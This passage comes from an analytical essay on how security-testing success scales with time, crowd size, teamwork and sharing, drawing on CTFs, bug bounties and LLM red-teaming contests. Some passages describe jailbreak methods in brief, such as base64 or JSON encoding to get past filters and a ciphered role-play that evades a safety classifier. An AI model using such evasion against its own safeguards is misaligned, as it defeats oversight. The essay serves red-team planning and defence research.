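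### Returns across the three phases

Suppose we count only breaches that use a new flaw. To use invented numbers, an attacker spends the first 10 hours learning and finds breaches at a rate of one per 50 hours. They spend the next 40 hours on standard methods and find one breach every 4 hours. After that, they rely on new ideas and find one every 40 hours.

| Hours worked | Expected breaches so far | Breaches per hour at that stage |
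|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.2 | 0.02, about to rise to 0.25 |
| 20 | 2.7 | 0.25 |
| 50 | 10.2 | 0.25, about to fall to 0.025 |
| 100 | 11.5 | 0.025 |

Doubling the work from 10 to 20 hours multiplies the number of breaches by 13.5, but going from 50 to 100 hours adds only 12%. Projecting the average pace of the first 50 hours forward would give about 23 breaches by hour 100, nearly twice the actual number.

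With these numbers, ten people working for 10 hours each would find two breaches between them on average, because all of them would still be learning. This is a reason to keep the same tester on for longer. After hour 50, as Brady and colleagues' remark suggests, there is a reason to switch to a fresh tester, provided the newcomer can learn the system quickly.

The discovery rate also rises at the end of the learning phase, which the model in the previous section doesn't allow.

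### Testing the constant hazard

A much larger group took part in a ten-day contest that HackerOne and Hack The Box, a company that runs security training and competitions, held in September 2025. *Breaking Guardrails, Facing Walls* (Bozdemir, Bertollo and Burgess, 2025) analyses the contest's logs. The contest had 11 challenges, such as getting a chatbot to reveal hidden data or give a support ticket the wrong priority. Of the 504 registrants, 217 solved at least one challenge, and the paper calls these "active". It uses "players" and "teams" interchangeably, so some registrants may be groups.

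Half of the active players had their first solve within 19 minutes of launching their first challenge. Measured from the start of the contest, the median was 13.6 hours, mostly because people started at different times. The times from first launch give a rough test of whether the hazard is constant. The last column here is calculated from the published counts.

| Time since first launch | Players without a solve at the start | First solves in this period | Average chance per hour |
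|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 hour | 217 | 158 | 73% |
| 1–2 hours | 59 | 15 | 25% |
| 2–6 hours | 44 | 21 | 15% |
| 6–12 hours | 23 | 5 | 4% |
| 12–24 hours | 18 | 7 | 4% |
| Over 24 hours | 11 | 11 | not calculable |

59 players needed more than an hour, and 23 needed more than six hours. With a constant hazard and the same median, about 25 would have needed more than an hour and practically nobody more than six.

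The hourly success rate can fall even if each player's chances stay the same. Suppose that half the players have a 50% chance of success every hour and the other half have a 5% chance. In the first hour, 27.5% of them succeed. After five hours, nearly all of the first group have finished, and the average chance for those who remain is about 7% per hour. The same sorting happens among flaws, because players find the easy ones first.

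Breaks for sleep and work also lower the later figures, because the measured time includes those breaks. Leaving out the people who never solved anything raises the later figures. If some of those people kept trying, including them would lower the chances in every row, most of all in the later rows.

Hannes Holm tested the assumption on real intrusions in *A Large-Scale Study of the Time Required to Compromise a Computer System* (2014). Across more than 260,000 computers over almost three years, a log-normal distribution fitted the times between intrusions significantly better than an exponential one. But the study measured calendar time on machines that many people could attack, so it can't show how one attacker's chances change as they work longer.

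The evidence is compatible with a constant hazard for one attacker working through known methods. A constant hazard is a poor assumption for a crowd of mixed ability or for anyone who has run out of known methods.

### How success falls with difficulty

In the HackerOne contest, 213 of the 217 active players (98%) solved the introductory challenge. Players had to solve something to count as active, which inflates this figure. Solves fell fairly gradually over the other nine "easy" challenges, to 133 (61%). The last challenge, the only one rated "medium", had 74 solves (34%).

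Part of the drop at the end comes from players who never tried the last challenge. Only 170 active players launched it, and 44% of them solved it. Players who had solved all ten other challenges were much more likely to succeed. The published counts imply that 72 of those 123 players (59%) solved the last one, compared with only two of the 47 others who launched it.

The contest's measure of effort was the number of times players launched a challenge. There were 2,116 launches and 1,772 solves, so about one launch in six didn't lead to a solve. The median active player solved 10 of the 11 challenges. A launch may cover two messages or a whole weekend of them, so launch counts are a poor measure of how hard people worked.

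Many players got past filters by writing their requests in a data format such as JSON or an encoding such as base64. These are standard methods in Jonsson and Olovsson's sense. The last challenge was harder because it required combining several steps.

NeuroGrid, another contest on the same platform, shows how much results depend on whether the people who fail are counted. It ran for 72 hours with 36 challenges at four levels of difficulty, according to Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers*. Hack The Box reports that of the 958 human-only teams that attempted at least one challenge, 441 (46%) completed one.

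Effort in the online game Gandalf, made by the security company Lakera, is measured in prompts instead of launches. Players try to get a password out of a language model, and each level adds stronger defences. For *Gandalf the Red*, Pfister, Volhejn and colleagues (2025) ran a randomised version for about five weeks in late 2024. They collected 279,675 prompts from 15,448 users in 36,286 sessions, where a session is one player's attempt at one level, for an average of 7.7 prompts per session and 18 per player.

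The randomised game had six levels, and players solved an average of 1.0 to 2.0 of them, depending on the model and its task. The last level combined a word filter, a second check by a language model and long instructions to the first model about tricks to refuse. Only 2.9% to 6.4% of the players who reached it beat it, although they had all beaten every defence in the middle levels. In the HackerOne contest, the rate was 59% among players who had likewise solved what came before. The two rates are hard to compare because the levels differ in difficulty and Gandalf's players could quit at any time.

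Most visits to Gandalf are short. By the time of the paper, more than a million people had spent a combined 25 years on the game, or about 13 minutes each. The total therefore provides plenty of evidence about people's first quarter of an hour but very little about their tenth hour.

The game does provide some evidence that persistence helps attackers. Pfister and colleagues took attacks that none of the middle levels' defences detected and simulated a rule that ends a session once the combined defence has flagged three prompts. The rule stopped 75% of these attacks, so most of them came from players who had kept trying after having at least three prompts flagged.

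### Slow players and players who will never succeed

A player who runs out of time or quits might have solved the challenge with another hour, or might never have solved it. Statisticians call such a record censored, because they know only that the solve time is longer than the time observed. The Gothenburg pilot recorded a failure for the student whose fake command was still waiting for a victim, although the attack might have succeeded with another week.

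Leaving out censored records makes a challenge look easier than it is. Suppose ten people attempt a challenge, with these invented results:

- Four solve it, after 1, 2, 3 and 6 hours.
- Four quit, after 2, 4, 5 and 7 hours.
- Two are still trying when the contest ends at hour 10.

The people who solved the task took 3 hours on average, but all ten people together worked for 50 hours and produced four solves. If the hazard (the rate of solves per hour worked) is constant, its best estimate is 4/50, or 0.08 per hour. That gives an average solve time of 12.5 hours, about four times the solvers' average.

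The Kaplan–Meier method, a standard tool in medical statistics, does not assume a constant hazard. At each time a solve occurs, it estimates the chance of solving by dividing the number of solves by the number of people still trying. It then multiplies together the chances of not solving.

| Hour of solve | Still trying | Chance of solving at that point | Estimated share still unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|
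| 1 | 10 | 1 in 10 | 90% |
| 2 | 9 | 1 in 9 | 80% |
| 3 | 7 | 1 in 7 | 69% |
| 6 | 4 | 1 in 4 | 51% |

The method estimates that 49% would have solved the challenge within ten hours if nobody had quit, compared with a raw figure of 40%. It assumes that the four who quit had the same prospects as those who carried on. The true figure could be as low as 40% if they quit because they were stuck, or as high as 80% if all four were about to succeed.

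Quitting can also remove the best attackers. Some of the Gothenburg students stopped taking part once they had full control of the network, disappointed that it had been so easy. Any later fall in the group's output would be partly due to their absence.

Even a good estimate for the first ten hours isn't enough to predict what would happen later. Suppose everyone succeeds eventually, with a constant hazard of 0.08 per hour. By hour 10, 55% will have solved the challenge. If instead half the people succeed after 3 hours on average and the other half never do, 48% will have solved it by hour 10. Ten people are far too few to tell these cases apart, but by hour 100 practically everyone will have succeeded in the first case and half in the second.

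It's also unclear whether more time would have helped players solve the last challenge in the HackerOne contest. Of the players who launched it, 96 didn't solve it, and the launch counts don't show how long they tried. Extra days would help if most of them were slow, but if most lacked a necessary skill, they would need training or a colleague who had it.

### How long experts take

Recent studies of AI systems need human solve times for security tasks, but the figures they use measure different things. AISI assigns each task in its narrow cyber suite a single estimate of how long an expert would need, though experts may differ widely.

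*AI task length horizons in offensive cybersecurity* (2025) relied heavily on first-solve times from contests. Its author agreed with a reader that these times come from the fastest group, while the time that matters is a typical expert's. If 100 independent teams each have a constant hazard and need 10 hours on average, the fastest will take about 6 minutes on average. With 1,000 such teams, it would take 36 seconds. A first-solve time therefore depends on how many teams entered as well as on the difficulty of the challenge.

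Time limits also create censored records. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* describes research in which people had eight hours to work on CTF challenges with the help of AI chatbots from August 2025. Novices and technical users, including some with a security background, found the harder challenges very difficult. Those who failed weren't quick enough to succeed in eight hours, but some might have succeeded with a week.

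To measure how much experts differ, researchers need to give several of them the same target. In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, Lin, Jones and colleagues (2026) did this with ten professionals on a live university network of about 8,000 machines.

In the HackerOne contest, which drew a more mixed group, a quarter of the active players had their first solve within 10 minutes of launching a challenge, while another quarter took more than 73 minutes. Experts alone would probably differ less on a task this easy.

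## What more people add

A larger group brings more skills and habits to a target, but its members also repeat each other's work. In the simplest case, members search independently, so one person's success or failure has no effect on anyone else's.

### Independent attackers

If each person succeeds with probability p, all n of them fail with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore:

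P(n) = 1 − (1 − p)^n

While n × p is small, P(n) is close to n × p, so doubling the number of people nearly doubles the chance of at least one break. As n grows, each extra person adds less to that chance, because it can't exceed 100%. The expected number of breaks, n × p, still grows in proportion to the number of people.

An OpenAI test suits this formula. In *IH-Challenge*, Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026) retrained GPT-5-Mini to prioritize instructions from higher-ranking sources. For example, if the operator tells the model to keep a PIN secret, it should do so even when a user claims the authority to see it. The researchers then paid 127 remote workers across the United States, whose education ranged from high school to a PhD, to attack three systems: the original model, the retrained model, and the retrained model with a monitor that checked its answers for violations. The 19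 types of task included extracting the PIN and making the model say a banned word, and the workers could refine their attacks as they went.

Usually 17 people attacked each combination of system and task type. Those who succeeded split a bounty, typically $510, so anyone who shared a working attack would have reduced their own payout. Guo and colleagues wanted to discourage sharing because it would have made individuals look more able than they were. The rule also makes the test close to one in which people search independently.

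| System | One worker (measured) | 5 workers | 17 workers | Workers needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 36.2% | 89% | over 99.9% | 7 |
| Retrained model | 11.7% | 46% | 88% | 25 |
| Retrained model with monitor | 7.1% | 31% | 71% | 41 |

The figures to the right of the measured column are calculated from the formula. Retraining cut an individual's success rate by two-thirds, but on these figures it would lower the rate for a crowd of 17 only from practically 100% to 88%. However, workers averaged 52 attempts per task on the retrained model, so 17 people would make about 890 attempts.

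### Easy tasks, hard tasks and the collective rate

The formula assumes that every task is equally hard. If a worker instead had a 50% chance of breaking each of the easiest fifth of the tasks on the retrained model, and about a 2% chance on each of the rest, the average would still be 11.7%. Seventeen people would almost certainly break all the easy tasks but would have only a 31% chance on each hard one, so they would break about 44% of the tasks overall, about half of what the formula gives. In the extreme case, where everyone breaks the same 11.7% of tasks and nobody breaks the others, seventeen people do no better than one.

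Differences between people have the opposite effect. If one of the 17 breaks every task and the other 16 each succeed about 6% of the time, the individual average is again 11.7%, but the group breaks every task. An individual average of 11.7% is therefore compatible with any group success rate from 11.7% to 100%.

Guo and colleagues don't report the share of tasks that at least one worker broke. It would take only one more number per task, the count k of workers who succeeded. If 17 people attacked a task, the chance that m of them, picked at random, include at least one success is:

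1 − C(17 − k, m) / C(17, m)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b people from a. For a task that two of the 17 broke, five people have a 51% chance. Averaged over all the tasks, this gives the collective rate for every crowd size up to 17, with no assumption that the tasks are equally hard. Any red team that keeps its participants apart could publish this curve at no extra cost.

*Dataset and Lessons Learned from the 2024 SaTML LLM Capture-the-Flag Competition* (Debenedetti, Rando and colleagues, 2024) reports a collective result from a contest at SaTML, a conference on the security of machine learning. Teams wrote defences to stop a language model from revealing a six-character secret, then tried to extract the secrets behind each other's defences. The success rate depends greatly on what one counts.

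| Unit | Successes | Total | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| One chat | 5,461 | 137,063 | 4% |
| One user against one defence | 747 | 1,800 | 42% |
| One team against one defence | 610 | 1,186 | 51% |
| All attackers against one defence | 44 | 44 | 100% |

On average, 27 teams attacked each defence. If 27 teams each had an independent 10% chance of breaking a defence, there would be a 94% chance that at least one succeeded. It is therefore unsurprising that every defence was broken, and this result can't show how much the defences differed in difficulty. The 51% figure may also be too high, because teams chose which defences to attack.

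### Thirty-five bug bounties

Bug bounties offer data on much larger crowds. In *Given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow?*, Maillart, Zhao and colleagues (2017) tested the title's maxim, which comes from the open-source developer Eric Raymond, on 35 programs run through HackerOne.

Across the programs, the number of bugs grew as the number of researchers to the power 1.10. A program with twice as many researchers had about 2.14 times as many bugs, and one with ten times as many researchers had about 12.6 times as many bugs. Time had a much weaker effect. The discovery rate fell as time to the power −0.4, the same decay that Lohn and Jackson use for bounty crowds. The total number of bugs therefore grows as time to the power 0.6, so doubling the time gives only about 1.5 times as many.

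A single researcher's chance of finding another bug in the same program also fell steeply as they found more. The paper gives its cap on one researcher's finds as 40 in one place and 400 in another, so it is unclear how far this curve extends.

Maillart and colleagues conclude that each person brings a distinct search environment. For example, one bug hunter may know payment systems well, and another may have built a tool for testing logins. Each soon runs out of bugs that suit their approach, and the program then gains more from a newcomer than from more of the same person's time. The hunter gains by moving to a newly launched program, where the easy bugs remain.

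This plausibly explains why returns to numbers diminish so little, but it can't by itself explain an exponent above 1. Suppose that hunters join a program at random, work independently and have any mix of skills. If a newcomer has probability q of finding a given flaw, n hunters find it with probability 1 − (1 − q)^n, and each extra hunter adds less to this than the one before. The same is true of the expected total over all flaws, so its exponent is at most 1. If hunters are very different from each other, they find fewer of the same flaws and the exponent stays close to 1 for longer as more join, but it never exceeds 1.

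In real bug bounties, 30% to 40% of submissions are duplicates, according to *Observations From an Online Security Competition and Its Implications on Crowdsourced Security* (Cuevas, Hogan and colleagues, 2022).

### Other explanations for the exponent

The study compares different programs, and nobody experimentally added hunters to any one of them. A large company with dozens of websites probably attracts more hunters than a small one and also has more bugs for them to find. Suppose that doubling the hunters on any one program would lead to 1.5 times as many bugs being found, and that programs with twice as many hunters contain 1.43 times as many bugs at every level of difficulty. The comparison across programs would then show 1.5 × 1.43, or about 2.14, times as many bugs found, as Maillart and colleagues reported. The true exponent for adding hunters to a single program would be only about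 0.58.

Differences in working hours could also distort the result, because the data count researchers and not the time they spent. Each time the number of researchers doubles, the number of bugs found rises to 7% more than double. Longer hours alone would explain that extra 7% if they led each researcher on a program with twice as many people to find 7% more bugs.

The time decay is just as hard to interpret. With an exponent of −0.4, the discovery rate in week 32 is a quarter of the rate in week 1. This could mean that three-quarters of the hunters have left and the rest find bugs as fast as ever, that everyone has stayed but the remaining bugs take four times as long to find, or that half the hunters have left and the others are half as productive. A manager should advertise for new hunters in the first case but could reasonably see the slowdown as progress in the second.

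Later data from the same platform only partly fit the account of hunters who take the easy bugs and move on. *Making Markets for Information Security* (Wachs, 2022) covers 124,172 publicly listed reports that 14,371 researchers made to 502 organisations between 2014 and 2021. Among researchers with at least two reports in a year, the average number of reports per organisation rose from between two and three in the early years to nearly four in 2020 and 2021. Wachs suggests that hunters had become better at finding organisations that suited them. If so, the steep personal decline that Maillart and colleagues measured may partly reflect a young market in which hunters were still trying out programs.

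Exponents of this kind have misled researchers before. Maillart also belonged to a group led by Didier Sornette that found output grew faster than team size in 104 of 164 open-source software projects. A second group, led by Ingo Scholtes, found that output grew more slowly than team size in all 58 projects it studied. In *Aristotle vs. Ringelmann* (2016), Maillart and Sornette grant that most research finds people less productive in larger groups, but argue that the two studies covered different kinds of project, since most of Sornette's had fewer than 50 contributors and all of Scholtes's had more.

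*Revisiting Aristotle vs. Ringelmann* (Gut and Goldman, 2024) checked this by applying each group's method to the other's projects. The choice of projects explained only part of the disagreement, and differences in measurement seemed to matter more. Sornette's group apparently dropped every 250-day period in which the link between team size and output was not statistically significant, which removed the slopes near zero. Scholtes's group compared each week's output with the number of people who had contributed over 295 days, so someone who made one change counted as a team member for most of a year.

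Anyone who studies a bug bounty also has to decide how long a hunter counts as part of the crowd. A hunter who filed one report in January and never came back could be counted for a week or for the life of the program, and the exponent will depend on that choice.

The evidence is more consistent for small teams. Gut and Goldman cite two other studies of open-source projects, and both found that output grew faster than team size in projects with fewer than 20 contributors. In one, the advantage began to shrink above ten people. But software developers build on each other's code, so these gains may not apply to bug hunters who work alone.

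### When a few people make most of the finds

*Bug Hunters' Perspectives on the Challenges and Benefits* (2023) cites earlier research finding that only a small fraction of hunters find a substantial number of bugs. Success was also uneven in the SaTML contest, where 30 of the 65 teams that attacked never extracted a secret, while the other 35 broke an average of 17 defences each.

When skill is this concentrated, a larger crowd helps mainly by raising the chance of including an expert. If one person in 100 is an expert, ten people picked at random have about a 10% chance of including one. The chance rises to 63% with 100 people and 95% with 300. These figures come from the formula for independent attackers, with p as the share of experts.

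Suppose 1% of people are experts who break a certain target 90% of the time, and nobody else ever breaks it. A random crowd of 100 then has about a 60% chance of breaking it, while a manager who can recognise an expert has a 90% chance with one person. A big crowd therefore partly substitutes for knowing whom to hire. It is most useful against a new kind of target, such as an unfamiliar safety classifier, where past results may be a poor guide to who will do well.

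Ability usually varies by degree, so the ability of the best of n people depends on the upper end of the distribution. The table compares a bell curve with a heavy-tailed distribution in which the share of people above a level x falls as 1/x².

| People drawn at random | Best of a bell curve, in standard deviations above average | Best of a heavy-tailed spread, relative to the best of ten |
|---|---|---|
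| 10 | 1.5 | 1 |
| 100 | 2.5 | 3.2 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 10 |

If ability follows a bell curve, each tenfold increase in the crowd improves its best member by less than the one before, whereas with the heavy tail each increase makes the best member about 3.2 times better. The lopsided bounty results look more like the heavy tail, but they reflect hours as well as ability, and a hunter with 200 finds may simply work at it full time.

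If a few hunters are much more skilled than the rest, the exponent could even exceed 1 without larger crowds making anyone more productive. Suppose that one hunter in 100 finds 100 bugs, everyone else finds one, and no two hunters find the same bug. Each hunter adds 1.99 bugs on average, whatever the size of the crowd. But a typical crowd of ten has none of the highly skilled hunters and finds 10 bugs, while a typical crowd of 1,000 has ten of them and finds 1,990. The typical total grows 199-fold while the crowd grows 100-fold, which gives an exponent of 1.15.

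This doesn't contradict the limit of 1, which applies to averages. Researchers usually fit power laws on log scales, which makes the fit follow typical programs more closely than average ones. An exponent of 1.10 could therefore mean only that small programs usually have no stars. A manager who doubled a crowd that already included several stars should not expect 2.14 times as many bugs.

### Fixed teams

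Strangers in a bounty can't easily avoid repeating each other's work, but teammates can divide the work up. Cuevas and colleagues held focus groups with the top five teams in picoCTF 2019 to learn how they do this. The contest ran online for two weeks and had 124 problems in six categories, including cryptography and web security. More than 90,000 people took part, and 18,201 teams solved at least one problem.

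The top five teams had 25 members in all. They recruited people by specialty, and most members took charge of one category, mainly so that two people wouldn't work on the same problem. When a specialist got stuck, a teammate with some knowledge of the category stepped in. Some members had never worked together before, and the members of the top three teams were all in different places.

To illustrate what a team can gain from this arrangement, suppose a specialist solves 80% of the problems in their own category and 20% in the other five.

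| Who works on what | Share solved | Attempts per problem |
|---|---|---|
| One specialist tries everything | 30% | 1 |
| Six specialists in the same category try everything | 78% | 6 |
| Six specialists in different categories each stick to their own | 80% | 1 |
| Six specialists in different categories try everything | 93% | 6 |

Six different specialists who divide the work do slightly better than six similar ones who all try everything, and they make only a sixth as many attempts. This supports the idea that distinct search environments are valuable, but the gain comes from knowing in advance which problems suit whom. CTF organisers label their challenges by category, whereas a red team has to guess how to divide the work because the flaws in a commercial product or an AI model aren't labelled.

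The picoCTF results don't show how much team size itself mattered, because Cuevas and colleagues studied only the winners and didn't compare large teams with small ones. Thirteen teams solved all 124 problems, so an extra member could only have saved those teams time.

Other contests vary much more in team size. *CTF Events* (Janse van Rensburg and Baker, 2021), written for the EU's cybersecurity agency, closely examined 22 notable contests and found that some set no limit on team size. It also observes that when challenges are independent, team members often take different categories and interact little. Such a team is close to a set of individuals with a shared score, and extra members help until there are no more challenges to hand out.

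The clearest cases of teams growing for advantage come from the competition final at DEF CON, a security conference in Las Vegas, where teams attack each other's services while protecting their own. The 2022 winner, Maple Mallard Magistrates, had 64 members from three groups (UBC Computer Science, 2022). It won again in 2023, when a Taiwanese team of 54 came third (e-Discovery Team, *DefCon Chronicles*, 2023). In 2025, Maple Mallard Magistrates came first of 12 teams, with 17% more points than the runner-up (CTFtime, 2025).

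The Overseers Collective, a group that applied to run the contest, argues in its *DEF CON Capture the Flag Organizers Proposal* (2025) that team size is now decisive. It describes teams that merge purely for headcount and then split into sub-teams that barely communicate. Organisers respond by adding more services to keep the contest difficult, which makes large teams even more useful. The Collective considers limits on team size artificial and hard to enforce. It proposes giving each team a single playing piece on a shared map, so that all members have to agree on where to go and large teams do worse if they coordinate poorly.

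The argument about parallel work is convincing, but the Collective was promoting its own format and gives no data. The winners' record doesn't settle whether extra people help either, because the merger added skill as well as people. One of the three merged groups, Carnegie Mellon's Plaid Parliament of Pwning, had already won five titles between 2013 and 2019, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Hacking Team Wins Super Bowl of Hacking for 6th Time*.

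Scores are also a poor measure of output, because a team with twice the points hasn't necessarily found twice as many flaws. At DEF CON, a team's points depend on how well its opponents attack and defend. In many other contests, a challenge is worth fewer points as more teams solve it.

There appears to be no controlled study of team size and CTF performance. Yam (2016), in *Strategies used in capture-the-flag events contributing to team performance*, knew of no formal study linking teams' strategies to their results, and six years later Cuevas and colleagues still found little research on how security teams work together. A proper test would randomly assign players to teams of, say, one, two, four and eight, give them the same challenges and record their hours. It would also need to compare each team with the same number of people working alone, because eight people working alone will together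 solve more than one person, even if teamwork adds nothing.

The SaTML data allow a rough version of that last comparison. On average, about 1.5 users from a team attacked each defence the team tried, and individual users succeeded 42% of the time. If about half the teams had one user on a defence and the rest had two, working independently, teams would have succeeded about 54% of the time. The actual rate was 51%, so a second teammate seems to have added slightly less than an independent attacker would have. But the gap is small and has several possible causes. Teammates may have joined in mainly on the hardest defences, or two of them may have used the same working attack, which would count as two successes for users but only one for the team.

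## What sharing and collaboration change

The formulas for independent attackers assume no communication, but teammates can tell each other what they have tried. This can help a group succeed where no member would have alone. It can also lead everyone to try the same thing.

### Two halves of one attack

Suppose a safety classifier guards an AI model. One tester discovers that the classifier can't read a certain cipher, but the model still refuses the request after decoding it. Another tester has written a role-play that the model goes along with, but the classifier blocks it because it is in plain text. Written in the cipher, the role-play would get past both defences. If neither tester would ever think of the other's idea, they could work separately for years without finding this combined attack, but could find it in an afternoon if they compared notes.

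The same reasoning applies to larger groups. Suppose each person has a 10% chance of having idea A and, independently, a 10% chance of having idea B. In independent search, one person needs both, which has a chance of 1% per person. In pooled search, it is enough that somebody has A and somebody has B. For n people, the chances of success are:

Independent: 1 − (1 − 0.1 × 0.1)^n

Pooled: [1 − (1 − 0.1)^n]²

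| People | Independent search | Pooled search |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 2 | 2% | 4% |
| 5 | 5% | 17% |
| 10 | 10% | 42% |
| 20 | 18% | 77% |
| 50 | 39% | 99% |

Going from two people to five multiplies the pooled chance by 4.6, a scaling exponent of about 1.7. The exponent is above 1 because the number of pairs of people grows faster than the number of people. Some sharing might also explain the 1.10 that Maillart and colleagues measured, since independent hunters can't produce an average exponent above 1, but bounty hunters have little reason to share.

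The pooled column assumes that people share everything and recognise at once when two ideas fit together. With 100 half-ideas on a shared page, there are 4,950 pairs to consider, most of them useless.

### When everyone follows the same lead

Now suppose that five testers each have time to try only one of the same five approaches. An early result suggests that one approach has a 50% chance of working. The other four have a 20% chance each.

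| What the testers do | Chance of at least one break |
|---|---|
| Everyone follows the promising lead | 50% |
| Each picks an approach at random, without talking | 64% |
| They agree that each will try a different approach | 80% |

Here the testers do best when they share their plans, second best when they don't talk, and worst when they share only the lead. The example assumes that an approach works either for everyone or for no one, so five people trying it achieve no more than one. If each of the five instead had an independent 50% chance of success with the promising approach, and all of them followed it, there would be a 97% chance that at least one succeeded. A manager therefore needs to know whether people fail at an approach because it cannot work or because it is hard to carry out.

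One compromise is to have people work alone until they have had time to develop different ideas, then pool their notes. Poker professionals have done something similar against a program, playing separately by day and comparing notes at night.

Testers can also take the same approach without talking to each other, because they all read the same instructions. Feffer and colleagues tested this with AI attackers, using five sets of instructions from real exercises with human testers. They rewrote each set for three types of harm and three levels of detail, which gave 45 versions. Overall, the attacks succeeded 18.3% of the time with the broadest descriptions of harm, 16.1% with the middle level and 17.3% with the most precise.

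The recovery at the most precise level came entirely from psychological harm. For physical harm and harm to people's autonomy, success fell at each step towards more detail. On one well-guarded model, success for physical harm fell from 13.9% to 5.3% when the instructions named a particular poison rather than physical harm in general, apparently because the explicit request triggered refusals.

Changing the type of harm in the testers' instructions shifted the odds of success by a factor of about 1.24 on average, nearly as much as changing the target model (1.31). If a campaign finds few problems of some kind, the instructions may be part of the reason.

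Attackers succeeded 21.7% of the time when the instructions included worked examples and 14.4% when they didn't. This evidence is weaker because the instructions came from five original texts, and the ones with examples differed from the others in other ways too. The main patterns also held when a stronger model wrote the attacks. But the researchers measured success rates, not the number of distinct flaws. If attackers imitate the examples, they might succeed more often but find fewer distinct flaws. A manager could guard against this by giving different testers different instructions.

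### How often two people find the same flaw

Software security researchers have measured overlap by checking how often someone finds a flaw that somebody else already knew about. They call this rediscovery.

*Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017) studied a private collection of more than 200 zero-day exploits from 2002 to 2016. A zero-day is a vulnerability for which nobody has released a fix, and an exploit is code that takes advantage of it. After a year, other people had found and disclosed about 5.7% of a given stockpile. CyberScoop reports that the figure was 0.87% over 90 days and 40% over the full 14 years.

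Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017), in *Taking Stock*, examined more than 2,600 vulnerabilities in the Chrome and Firefox browsers, the Android phone system and OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. They found that more than one party had reported 12.7% of them. The rate was 10.8% for Chrome, 14% for Firefox and 21.9% for Android. These figures are corrected from the paper's first version, which relied on duplicate labels in Chrome's bug database. Many of those labels came from Google's automated testing system or from one person reporting the same flaw twice.

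The largest of the three datasets comes from Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome. Sivagnanam, Atefi and colleagues collected security reports from 2008 to 2021 for *On the Benefits of Bug Bounty Programs* (2021). The reports covered 17,826 original flaws and 3,343 duplicates. They found people or automated tools had rediscovered about 10% of the flaws.

Even this one dataset gives three possible duplicate rates. About 10% of flaws had a duplicate, there were 19 duplicates for every 100 flaws, and 16% of all reports were duplicates. If the duplicates had been spread across flaws at random, about 17% of flaws would have had at least one. The actual figure is lower because some flaws had several duplicates, as one would expect if some are much easier to find than others.

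| Study | Flaws examined | What counts as rediscovery | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ablon and Bogart | Zero-days in a private collection | Somebody else finds and discloses the flaw | 5.7% in a year |
| Herr and colleagues | Reported flaws in four products | A different party reports the same flaw | 12.7% |
| Sivagnanam and colleagues | Reported flaws in Chromium | Any report that the project marked as a duplicate | About 10% |

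An earlier study by Andy Ozment estimated the rediscovery rate at just under 8% for flaws in Microsoft's security bulletins from 2002 to 2004, based on only 14 rediscovered flaws.

### Why the rates differ

The studies observed flaws for different lengths of time. People stop reporting a flaw once the product's owner fixes it. Chromium's developers fixed half of its flaws within 8 days of the first report, and half of the fixes reached users within 55 days. A flaw in a secret stockpile can remain unfixed for years.

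Sivagnanam and colleagues allowed for this by estimating the daily chance of rediscovery for flaws whose fix had not yet been released. Their fitted curve gives about 2% on the first day, 0.2% on the tenth and 0.02% on the hundredth. Extended to a full year, the curve adds up to about 11%, roughly twice the rate for the private collection over the same period. A longer wait therefore can't explain the whole difference, and on its own would raise the private collection's rate.

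The kind of flaw probably matters too. The private collection contains only flaws that skilled people had turned into working exploits, and these may be harder to find than the flaws in an average bounty report. Ablon and Bogart could also count only the flaws that became public, so their figure would miss cases where a foreign intelligence service found the same flaw and kept quiet. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* similarly notes that how often zero-days become public isn't quite the question that most concerns critics of government stockpiling, and it describes the dataset as small and possibly unrepresentative.

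The age of the flaws in a stockpile also matters. Ablon and Bogart estimate that an exploit lasts 6.9 years on average before it becomes known, though about a quarter don't last 18 months. If exploits became known at a constant rate, that average would mean losing about 13% in a year, more than double their 5.7%. One possible reason for the mismatch is that a stockpile consists largely of older exploits, which have lasted because they are hard to find.

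The steep fall in Chromium's daily rate is also evidence that rediscoveries aren't independent. If people searched independently at a steady pace, and easy and hard flaws were fixed equally fast, an unfixed flaw would be as likely to be rediscovered on day 100 as on day 1. A new feature or tool probably draws several people to the same code at once. Heartbleed, a serious flaw in OpenSSL, went unnoticed for about two years, and then a Google researcher and a Finnish security firm found it within a few days of each other. Herr and colleagues found that over 60% of rediscoveries in Chrome and Android came within a month of the original disclosure.

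### Overlap and the number of flaws left

The overlap between two teams' findings can help estimate how many flaws remain. Suppose two teams test the same product separately and each finds 20 flaws, with two in common. The second team has then found 10% of the first team's flaws. If it also found about 10% of all the others, its 20 flaws are about a tenth of the total, so there are about 200. Together the teams have found 38, so about 162 remain. If they had ten flaws in common instead, the estimated total would be 40, with ten left to find.

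The general formula, which ecologists use to estimate animal populations, is:

N = n1 × n2 / m

Here n1 and n2 are the numbers of flaws that the two teams find, m is the number that both find, and N is the estimated total.

Low overlap means that each flaw is hard for the second team to find. It points to many remaining flaws only if that team still finds many. Suppose the second team finds only three flaws, two of which the first team has already found. It has still found only 10% of the first team's flaws, but the estimated total is now 30 instead of 200.

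The formula also assumes that the second team is equally likely to find a flaw whether or not the first team found it. The estimate is too low if some flaws are easier for everybody to find, and too high if the teams look in different places. For example, among reports on Chromium's stable releases, memory errors of one common type made up 43% of those from Google's staff and 22% of those from outsiders, who reported more problems in the user interface. Little overlap between two such groups could simply reflect their different interests.

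The overlap that matters most to a system's defender is between the bugs it finds and the bugs attackers find. In Ross Anderson's example, the defender had a 1% chance of having found the attacker's bug after a year. The comparable real-world figure, from the private collection, is a 5.7% chance that someone outside the group had found a given bug after a year. Most of the group's exploits would still have worked a year later.

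The overlap appears much higher in Chromium's records, where outside researchers reported 92 of the 170 flaws that attackers exploited (54%). But many of the reports came after the attacks, so some researchers may have learned about a flaw by studying an attack instead of finding it independently.

### How attackers reuse one finding

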